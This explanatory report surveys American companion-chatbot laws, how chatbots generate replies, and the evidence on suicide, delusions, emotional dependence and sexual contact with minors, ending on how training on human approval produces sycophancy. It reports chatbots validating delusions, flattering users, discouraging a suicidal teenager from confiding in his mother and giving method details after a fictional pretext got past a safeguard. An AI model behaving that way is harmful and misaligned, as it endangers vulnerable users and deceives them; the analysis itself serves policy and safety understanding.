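# Do chatbot safety laws target the causes of conversational harm?

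## What do chatbot safety laws require, and which chatbots do they cover?

Chatbot safety laws regulate artificial intelligence (AI) systems that converse with the public. Most concern companion chatbots, which converse in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user over many sessions, as a friend, partner or confidant would. New York enacted the first such law in May 2025, and by December 2026 twelve American states had one. The early laws rely on notices that the chatbot is not a person, referrals to crisis lines for users who write about suicide, and some extra protection for minors. Two laws from autumn 2026, in California and New York, go further by listing things a chatbot may not do in conversation with a child.

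Researchers have described several failure modes, or recurring ways the models behind chatbots behave badly. A model may flatter the user and agree at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy). Its safeguards may become less reliable as a conversation gets longer (safety degradation). It may move away from the character its developer trained it to have (persona drift), or drop its usual limits because the user has presented the conversation as fiction (role-play framing). Whether the laws fit these failures depends on which ones each measure addresses and which users it protects. Understanding that requires some knowledge of how a chatbot produces a sentence.

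### How a chatbot produces a reply

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer sets those numbers by running the model on a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusting them so that the model better predicts what comes next. Given some text, the finished model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write a reply, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the program builds each reply from these random draws rather than retrieving a stored answer, the same message can get a different reply on a second try.

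A model with only this training continues text. It does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests, so developers train it further, in large part on human approval. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two replies to the same message. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher on the second model. Some developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, or have another AI model grade replies against written principles. People mostly prefer correct and useful replies, but they also tend to like agreement and praise, and a record of which reply they preferred does not show why they preferred it.

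The model keeps no record of a conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the program gives the model the conversation so far, ending with the new message. The context window is the text the model can take into account. Its size is limited, so when a conversation gets too long, the program has to drop or summarize the oldest turns. Everything in the window can affect the next token, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. In products with persistent memory, the program also saves information from earlier conversations and inserts it into the window of a later one.

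The context window usually starts with a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company that runs the product, which the user normally does not see. A system prompt can give the chatbot a name, a personality and a backstory, or confine it to questions about train tickets. A company without its own model can build a companion this way on a model rented from another firm. The laws put their duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Chatbot laws* that this holds whichever language model the operator uses.

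Many products also run classifiers, separate models that sort messages into categories. A classifier might estimate the probability that a message expresses suicidal intent. If the estimate passes a threshold, the program displays a hotline number or blocks the model's reply. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but also interrupts more people who are not.

A legal measure can apply at any of these points. A notice that the user is talking to an AI is a line of text that the program displays at set times, and adding it can leave the model unchanged. A classifier can trigger a crisis referral. A limit on memory changes what goes into the context window. A ban on flattery applies to the words the model generates, so an operator has to comply through training, the system prompt or filtering the replies.

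### The first generation: notices and crisis referrals

New York's Article 47, a new article of the state's general business law, became law on 9 May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It took effect on 5 November 2025, making New York the first state to regulate emotionally responsive "AI companions", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. The article's text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), gives operators two duties. They must have a crisis protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a service such as the 988 hotline. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues. Both duties cover users of every age, with no separate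 rules for minors.

California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is not human only where a reasonable person would mistake it for one (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Operators must also have a crisis protocol that covers all users, and must publish its details. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, at least every three hours, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators will report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued.

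Ten more states enacted laws in 2026. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a running table from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. The new laws largely keep California's two tiers, with a short set of duties toward all users and a longer one toward minors, but many are stricter in the details. Washington and Oregon acted first, in March. Washington's law requires operators to give every user a notice every three hours, or every hour for known minors, and to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Oregon's law has no recurring notice for adults. For users whom the operator knows or has reason to believe are minors, it restricts simulated romantic interest and messages of loneliness or abandonment when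 the user wants to end the conversation.

The first generation of laws had already begun to require more than notices before the autumn. Connecticut went furthest. Most states require reasonable measures against certain outputs, but Connecticut forbids operators to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of specified harmful interactions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Several of the 2026 laws also bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends that restriction to other licensed occupations, including dietitians and attorneys.

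### The second generation: lists of forbidden behavior

On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, officially called Adam's Law. It replaces SB 243's brief requirements for minors with a longer set. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators either to determine each user's age or to give every user the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must reduce the risks they find. For child users, persistent memory and push notifications are off by default, and use is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

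The law then lists fourteen kinds of conduct toward a child that the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. Some involve plainly dangerous content, such as encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating. Others concern how the chatbot talks to the child, such as claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or praising the child out of proportion to the context. An operator that keeps children out is exempt from nearly all of these requirements. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that such an operator need only establish or estimate whether a user is a minor, which is called age assurance, and publish a description of how it does so.

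Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. The section that removes SB 243's duties toward known minors has no delayed start, while the defaults, the notices for children and the list of forbidden conduct do not apply until July. If the statutes are read literally, California will not require break reminders for minors during those six months. The general notice and the crisis protocol will still be required throughout.

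New York's second law, S9051B, adds an Article 48 to the general business law. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026. Its effective date is 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026, final section; LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*; Associated Press in ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026), so operators had about nine weeks to prepare.

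New York's Article 48 defines twelve "unsafe AI companion features" and makes it unlawful to provide them to minors. The list overlaps heavily with California's and includes sexual content, the promotion of suicide, encouragement to keep secrets, flattery or sycophancy, and any output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or feels emotions. Some entries restrict ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not present outputs to a minor as its personal opinions, bring up the minor's feelings unprompted, or use information about the minor's health or personal matters from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. Another entry lets the attorney general add features by regulation. California requires reasonable measures, while New York prohibits the features themselves. A New York operator may offer them only to users it has confirmed, by an accepted method, are not minors, so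 adults who have not been checked also get the restricted version.

Justine Gluck, the Future of Privacy Forum analyst who co-wrote the tracker, told the Associated Press that the New York law moves from basic disclosures and crisis protocols to rules on how chatbots are designed and operate. The two autumn laws set such rules only for minors. For adults, New York and California still require the 2025 notices and crisis protocols.

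New York has a third measure, in its May 2026 budget. It sets safety standards for social media and gaming platforms that minors use. It also "limits AI companions by default", according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Proposal to Protect Kids Online Included in State Budget* (2026).

### How many states, and which laws are in force

Published counts of the states with chatbot laws range from eleven to fifteen, partly because they were made on different dates. Eichen and Leong's June 2026 survey of chatbot laws counted eleven states, with a bill in Hawaii awaiting the governor's signature. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), from the same month, gives a total of twelve but names the same eleven and also treats Hawaii as pending. Hawaii's governor then signed the bill, and on 1 September Tobey and colleagues listed twelve states: California, Colorado,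 Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. The autumn laws came from two states already on that list, so the total remains twelve.

The remaining difference between the counts comes from which laws each author includes. Gluck and Fryc count fifteen states because they include laws on chatbots of any kind, which adds Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Maine's law, according to their table, requires only a notice that the chatbot is not human. Utah's belongs to a separate group of laws on mental health chatbots, which Tobey and colleagues find in at least eight states. New Hampshire made it a form of child endangerment for a chatbot to encourage sexual conduct, drug use, self-harm or violence, according to ABA Journal's *State Regulation*. According to the same source, Texas prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or violence but has no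 special rules for companion chatbots. Twelve is the right count for the laws at issue here, which combine a notice with a crisis protocol for conversational AI.

Only a few of the twelve states' laws are in force in early December 2026. New York's Article 47, California's SB 243 and Hawaii's law certainly are, but Connecticut's status is unclear. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* gives a start date of 1 October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues list the law among those that begin in 2027. The Connecticut act also covers social media, and its parts may start at different times, which would explain the disagreement. Oregon's and Washington's laws begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's Article 48, and the other states' laws follow during that year. Nearly all the requirements stricter than a notice and a hotline number have yet to take effect, so there is hardly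 any experience with them.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

States define a covered chatbot differently, and the definition often matters more than the list of duties. New York's Article 47 has the narrowest definition. It defines an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalize the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. A system must do all three, so one that never asks an unprompted emotional question appears to fall outside the law. Oregon adopted nearly the same test.

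California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than what it was designed for. The definition covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. This capability test is much wider than a design test, since a product sold for homework and email can still meet a lonely person's social needs. Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition, while Washington's definition follows it but leaves out the phrase about social needs.

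Another group of states has no relationship requirement, and a chatbot doesn't need memory, a persona or emotional content to be covered. In their June survey, Eichen and Leong interpret the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as covering any conversational AI service that is open to the general public and primarily simulates human conversation. Tobey and colleagues also include Connecticut in this group.

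New York's Article 48 is at least as broad. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Companions are only one example, and Article 48 defines them using the first two paragraphs of Article 47's older definition, without the third, which contains the exclusions. Article 48 therefore covers almost any system that converses, while Article 47 covers only a small class of products.

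Exemptions narrow these definitions further. Tobey and colleagues found that every state except Hawaii exempts some business or single-purpose chatbots, but the conditions vary. SB 243 exempts an airline's customer service bot if its only purpose is customer service or another listed business use. Washington exempts it, according to Mayer Brown's summary, if it does not sustain a relationship and produce outputs likely to stir emotion. Article 48 exempts it only if it is unable to respond on other topics, so a bot that can also discuss a passenger's personal problems is not exempt.

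California's SB 243 exempts a video game character if its replies stay within the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses. Article 48 has no exemption for games. As worded, it treats a game character that runs on a language model and talks freely with a player in New York as a covered AI companion. Making such a character comply would be difficult, because a generated line suggesting that a fictional character is human or alive counts as an unsafe feature.

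General assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use for work, study and company, are the hardest case under the older laws. Article 47 excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. An operator can argue that this describes its assistant and that it never designed the assistant to simulate a relationship. Persistent memory and a warm conversational style weaken this argument but do not clearly defeat it. The operator's case is harder to make in California. Eichen and Leong conclude that the state's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because a system need not exist for companionship if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user prompts it to. The exemption for productivity tools does not help much, because it covers only bots with no use beyond the listed purposes.

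The broader definitions leave less doubt about coverage. A publicly available assistant that answers in conversation fits the definitions in Colorado and similar states, unless its operator can show that simulating conversation is not its primary function. It also fits Article 48, whose exemption for research and technical assistance applies only to systems that cannot leave their topic. In May 2026, The Business Council objected in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) that an earlier draft would cover the educational, research and general-purpose tools that minors use every day. The objection about scope also applies to the signed text. From January, a general assistant that a sixteen-year-old in New York asks for help with an essay will be covered as an AI companion.

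States can also reach the same products through other laws. Eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, according to ABC News. Such laws do not depend on any definition of a companion.

### The measures by state

The table covers all twelve states, including those whose laws have not yet taken effect. The reminder intervals come from MultiState, except Hawaii's, which comes from Gluck and Fryc. The two sources differ on Georgia, where only Gluck and Fryc list an hourly reminder for minors.

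| Measure | Users it protects | States |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | All | All twelve; in California and Oregon, for adults, only where a reasonable person could take it for a human |
| Reminder every three hours | All | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island; Connecticut and Washington for adults |
| Reminder every three hours | Minors | California (SB 243, until the end of 2026), Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
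| Reminder every hour | Minors | Connecticut, Hawaii, Washington; Georgia according to Gluck and Fryc |
| Crisis protocol with referral | All | All twelve |
| Further steps after repeated or severe signs of crisis | All | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Extra duties toward minors, such as limits on sexual content | Minors | All except Rhode Island; New York through Article 48 |
| Duty to determine or estimate age | All | California (Adam's Law), Colorado, New York (Article 48); Georgia in some cases |
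| Limits on flattery or sycophancy | Minors | California (from July 2027), New York (Article 48), Washington |
| Limits on memory | Minors | California (from July 2027), New York (Article 48) |
| Default limits on session length and daily use | Minors | California (from July 2027) |
| Risk assessment before release; independent audit | Minors | California (assessments from July 2027, first audits due by 2029) |

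## What harms are documented, and did the chatbots cause them?

Chatbot laws respond to four harms: self-harm and suicide, delusional beliefs, emotional dependence, and sexual or otherwise abusive contact with minors. Randomized trials show that a chatbot's manner can change how attached people become to it. Evidence on suicide and delusions, by contrast, comes mostly from lawsuits and individual case histories, which can show in detail what a chatbot wrote but not what would have happened without it. Sexual messages to a child are harmful in themselves, so the main open question is how often chatbots send them.

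### How to judge causation

A chatbot caused a harm if, without it, the harm would not have happened or would have been less likely or less severe. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so researchers compare groups. In a randomized trial, they assign people to conditions by chance, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including loneliness and earlier illness. If the groups then have different outcomes, the condition is probably the reason.

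Trials are poor at detecting rare events. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 3,500 participants would most likely include no cases, because the expected number is only 0.35. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and at the same rate more than 90,000 of them would be seriously harmed.

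Without random assignment, a link between chatbot use and distress has several possible explanations. Distress may lead people to use chatbots more (reverse causation). People who turn to chatbots for company may also already differ from other users, for instance because they live alone or are ill (selection).

A count of deaths among users is also hard to interpret without a base rate, the number of deaths to expect among similar people who do not use chatbots. The worldwide suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a population of 900 million would lose roughly 80,000 people a year to suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of them would have written to it about their plans. A few dozen known cases therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT raises the risk. Counting individual cases would not reveal a 5% rise, even though that would mean 4,000 more deaths a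 year.

Courts ask the narrower question of whether a product contributed to one person's harm. In a California civil suit, the plaintiffs must persuade a jury that the product was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. The product need not be the only cause, and an earlier illness does not by itself defeat the claim.

### The Raine case: the family's account

The most detailed public record of a suicide after chatbot use concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their account in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* is a set of allegations, though it quotes the stored chats at length.

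Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He had a paid subscription and used the GPT-4o model. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety, loneliness and the deaths of his dog and his grandmother, and in December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him. From January 2025, ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods. He told it about four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and after two of them he uploaded photographs of his injuries.

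The family alleges that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. In March he averaged 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT and often stayed on past two in the morning.

OpenAI's moderation classifier scored each message and image for signs of self-harm. According to the complaint, it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with a probability above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week in April. Yet the last photograph, which showed Adam's preparations for his death, scored 0%. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text. ChatGPT's persistent memory had stored that he was 16, so it had his age without any age check.

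Many of ChatGPT's replies to Adam did suggest help. The complaint itself describes crisis resources and gentle suggestions to reach out, after which the conversation continued on the same subject. Other replies discouraged him from seeking help. When Adam wrote that he wanted someone in his family to find evidence of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to leave the evidence out. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, it told him that avoiding opening up to her was "honestly wise." The day before he died, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents, and in their last exchange it assessed his preparations.

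In a March exchange quoted by the family, Adam used a fictional pretext. ChatGPT had offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and had added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. It showed some resistance to his next question and listed crisis resources. Adam answered that he was building a character, and ChatGPT then gave the information. The family's lawyers argue that the earlier offer had taught him how to get past the safeguard. He used no such pretext in the final exchange, where he described what he had prepared and ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking". Fictional framing can therefore explain only part of what went wrong.

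The family also blames changes to ChatGPT's instructions. They allege that until May 2024 OpenAI required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, and that it then told the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked for "extra care" instead. Adam's use rose steeply after the February change, but his crisis was deepening in the same weeks, so we cannot tell from the timing how much of an effect the new instructions had and how much was due to his illness.

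### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that it was "not caused by ChatGPT", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. They pointed out that Adam had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it, and wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

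OpenAI put part of the blame on Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and on other people's failure to respond to his distress, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss. The company also said he had tried to circumvent the safeguards. According to the Wikipedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company contends that he pretended his questions were for a character and that he also used a suicide forum.

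OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability, given what ChatGPT wrote on the last night.

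The two sides agree on several important facts. The complaint quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which fits OpenAI's claim that the danger existed before he used ChatGPT. The family also does not deny that ChatGPT referred him to helplines. His father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, particularly when Adam had asked for specific information, according to the Oman Observer.

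The number of referrals depends on what counts as one. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reported that the family's lawyers gave the account data to the Washington Post. The Post's *74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging* (2025) gave a lower count than OpenAI's. Storyboard18 describes the 74 warnings as hotline alerts between December and April, while OpenAI's figure of more than 100 also includes suggestions to contact trusted people. Of the 377 flagged messages, 74 is about a fifth and 100 is just over a quarter, so even if every referral followed a flagged message, most flagged messages drew none.

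The complaint also says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while Adam mentioned it 213 times. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide.

The record is strong evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. In its published objection, OpenAI says the quotations need more context but does not say they are false. It is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused Adam's death. His history suggests that he was already at risk, which probably explains at least some of his growing use. But ChatGPT also gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and assessed his final preparations, and these replies could plausibly have increased the danger. The evidence fits a contributing cause better than a sole cause.

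No court has decided whether chatbots caused the documented harms. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raine case with eleven other suits against OpenAI for coordinated proceedings, and paused all twelve until a new judge was assigned. OpenAI had supported this step and the Raines had opposed it. By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was approving a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The cases were still well short of trial.

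### Other suicides, and how many users are at risk

The first lawsuit by a family against a chatbot company over a suicide was filed in October 2024. It concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who had used Character.AI, an app on which users talk to fictional characters. *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that a federal judge rejected a request by Character.AI and Google to dismiss the suit. Such a ruling means that the claims are strong enough to proceed, assuming the alleged facts are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury examined the cause of Setzer's death.

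Five of the first eight suits in the ChatGPT proceedings concern deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so three of the five were adults, whom the two autumn laws do not protect. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the San Francisco court that all eight suits involve the same version of ChatGPT. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how often newer models fail in the same way.

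*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that five private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in the same week of October 2026 as the eight states. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the plaintiffs, filed one of the new suits, over the death of a 15-year-old.

Lawsuits can increase even if harms do not. Lawyers choose the clearest cases, and families can sue only if they find the chats. A user who wrote to a chatbot in a crisis and felt better has no reason to sue. But lawsuits can make companies produce transcripts and internal documents that researchers could not otherwise see.

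In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Its February 2026 update gave no new percentages. If the October shares still held among 900 million weekly users, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania.

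These figures describe what people write and are not diagnoses. OpenAI published no figure for comparable people who do not use ChatGPT, so the estimates cannot show whether the product makes anyone suicidal. They do show that how a chatbot handles a crisis matters for a very large number of people, whatever caused the crisis.

### Delusional beliefs

In a typical report of a delusion, a user grows increasingly confident in a false belief over a long conversation while the chatbot keeps confirming it. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, came to believe through conversations with ChatGPT that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025) in his case alleges that he had previously used ChatGPT for nearly two years as an ordinary tool for emails and other work. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in New York, told the New York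 Times in 2025 that ChatGPT had reinforced his belief that he was living in a simulation and advised him to stop taking his medication.

Jacob Irwin talked with ChatGPT about a theory of faster-than-light travel. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf, alleges that he developed an "AI-related delusional disorder" and spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals. The standard diagnostic manuals don't list this disorder, and its name implies that AI caused it, which his lawyers have to prove.

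In the gravest of these cases, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that related cases in state court did not justify dismissing or pausing the suit (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

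Selection is an even bigger problem here than with suicide, because psychosis often begins with no outside trigger and people with delusions have always found support for them somewhere. In a July 2026 suit, a plaintiff with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had already shared with it (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A court would have to estimate how severe his episode would have become without the chatbot. Brooks's two years of uneventful use make it less likely that a lasting trait explains everything, but he could still have developed an illness later by coincidence.

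In 2026, psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark reported that they had searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. The true number could be higher, since clinicians do not routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, since a note that a patient discussed a delusion with ChatGPT does not establish that ChatGPT made it worse. The records also do not show how many patients used chatbots without any problem, so the researchers could not calculate the risk of harm from them.

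For delusions, the causal claim rests on case reports and a plausible mechanism, sycophancy, which researchers can test in experiments. A chatbot more plausibly strengthens or prolongs a false belief than produces psychosis in someone with no vulnerability to it.

### Emotional dependence

Attachment to a chatbot is the harm with the best experimental evidence, because researchers can study it in ordinary volunteers within a few weeks. Results differed across three randomized trials, which had different research questions.

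A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect.

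Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but they chose how much to use it, so this result is a correlation. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, heavy use may have made people lonelier, or both. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is worse than not using one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included such a group. The researchers assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the researchers had not assigned those perceptions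 either. A trial of this size can rule out a large average effect of light use, but not a small average effect or severe effects on a few people.

The clearest causal finding comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers changed the chatbot's behavior directly with a steering vector, a set of numbers they add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The trait was relationship-seeking, which meant showing emotion and humor, claiming lived experience, disclosing things about itself and expressing interest in the user's life. The team made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm.

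In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

Participants who used a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot reported more sadness when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, than those who used a relationship-avoiding one. They also felt better understood, by 10 points, and relied on the chatbot slightly more, by just under 3. Participants were most attached to moderately warm versions, not the warmest. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve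 participants' psychological or social health.

Because the researchers assigned the chatbot's manner at random, the manner caused these differences. The differences are modest, however, and sadness at the end of a conversation is much less serious than the dependence the lawsuits describe. The topic affected reliance more than the manner did. People who discussed emotional matters scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy. A law that makes chatbots less affectionate would not remove the effect of topic.

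Before the trial began, a third of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these users (68%) had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to products designed for companionship. If Americans behave similarly, a law that defines companion chatbots narrowly would miss most of the use it is meant to address.

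The trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Guingrich and Graziano included only adults, while the strictest rules on simulated affection protect only minors. Teenagers may be more susceptible, but neither trial tested that.

### Sexual and abusive contact with minors

The evidence on sexual contact consists of transcripts, company documents and tests in which adults pose as children. Setzer's mother alleged that chatbots on Character.AI had engaged in sexual role-play with her son. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages. The document does not show how often the chatbots had such conversations.

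The case for banning chatbots from sending sexual messages to children does not depend on a trial, which no ethics board would approve. An adult who sends such messages to a child does wrong even if no one can later measure an injury, and legislators have applied the same reasoning to chatbot operators. Causation matters for a different claim, that these conversations leave children distressed or make them easier for human abusers to exploit. That claim is plausible, but it rests on individual accounts and on comparison with abuse by people.

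People outside the companies also don't know how often these conversations happen. The companies could estimate this from their chat logs, but the annual reports required by California's SB 243 will cover crisis referrals, not sexual content.

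## How does sycophancy do harm, and do the laws reach it?

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree at the expense of accuracy, is the most plausible explanation of how a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. It also affects people who will never have delusions. In experiments, a chatbot that took the user's side in a quarrel made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologize. New York and California will restrict sycophancy from 2027, but mainly toward minors. California's wording covers open praise much better than subtle agreement.

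### Why training on human approval rewards agreement

Developers train chatbots on people's choices between replies, and those choices tend to favor agreement. Sharma and colleagues found this in 2024 in preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The model that scores replies during training therefore learns to score agreement higher.

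Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model would endorse it in 30% of replies and correct it in the rest. If endorsements score one point higher than corrections and the training pressure is one, each endorsement becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a correction. Endorsements then make up about 54% of replies, or 76% if the training pressure is doubled.

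The same formula implies that training does little damage where the model already gives the same answer almost every time. If it endorses the belief only once in 1,000 replies, a one-point advantage raises that to fewer than three in 1,000. Sycophancy should therefore grow most where the model's answers are less consistent, as with many questions about a user's private life. Average scores can also mislead developers, because even if corrections score higher on average, strong training pressure can still increase flattery when a few flattering replies score extremely high. Shapira and colleagues found that scoring models often favored agreement, and that this changed the chatbot's behavior in every setup they tried. They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, so developers can address the problem without giving up human feedback.

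### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of such a failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine had used. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

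The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that persistent memory sometimes made the effect worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

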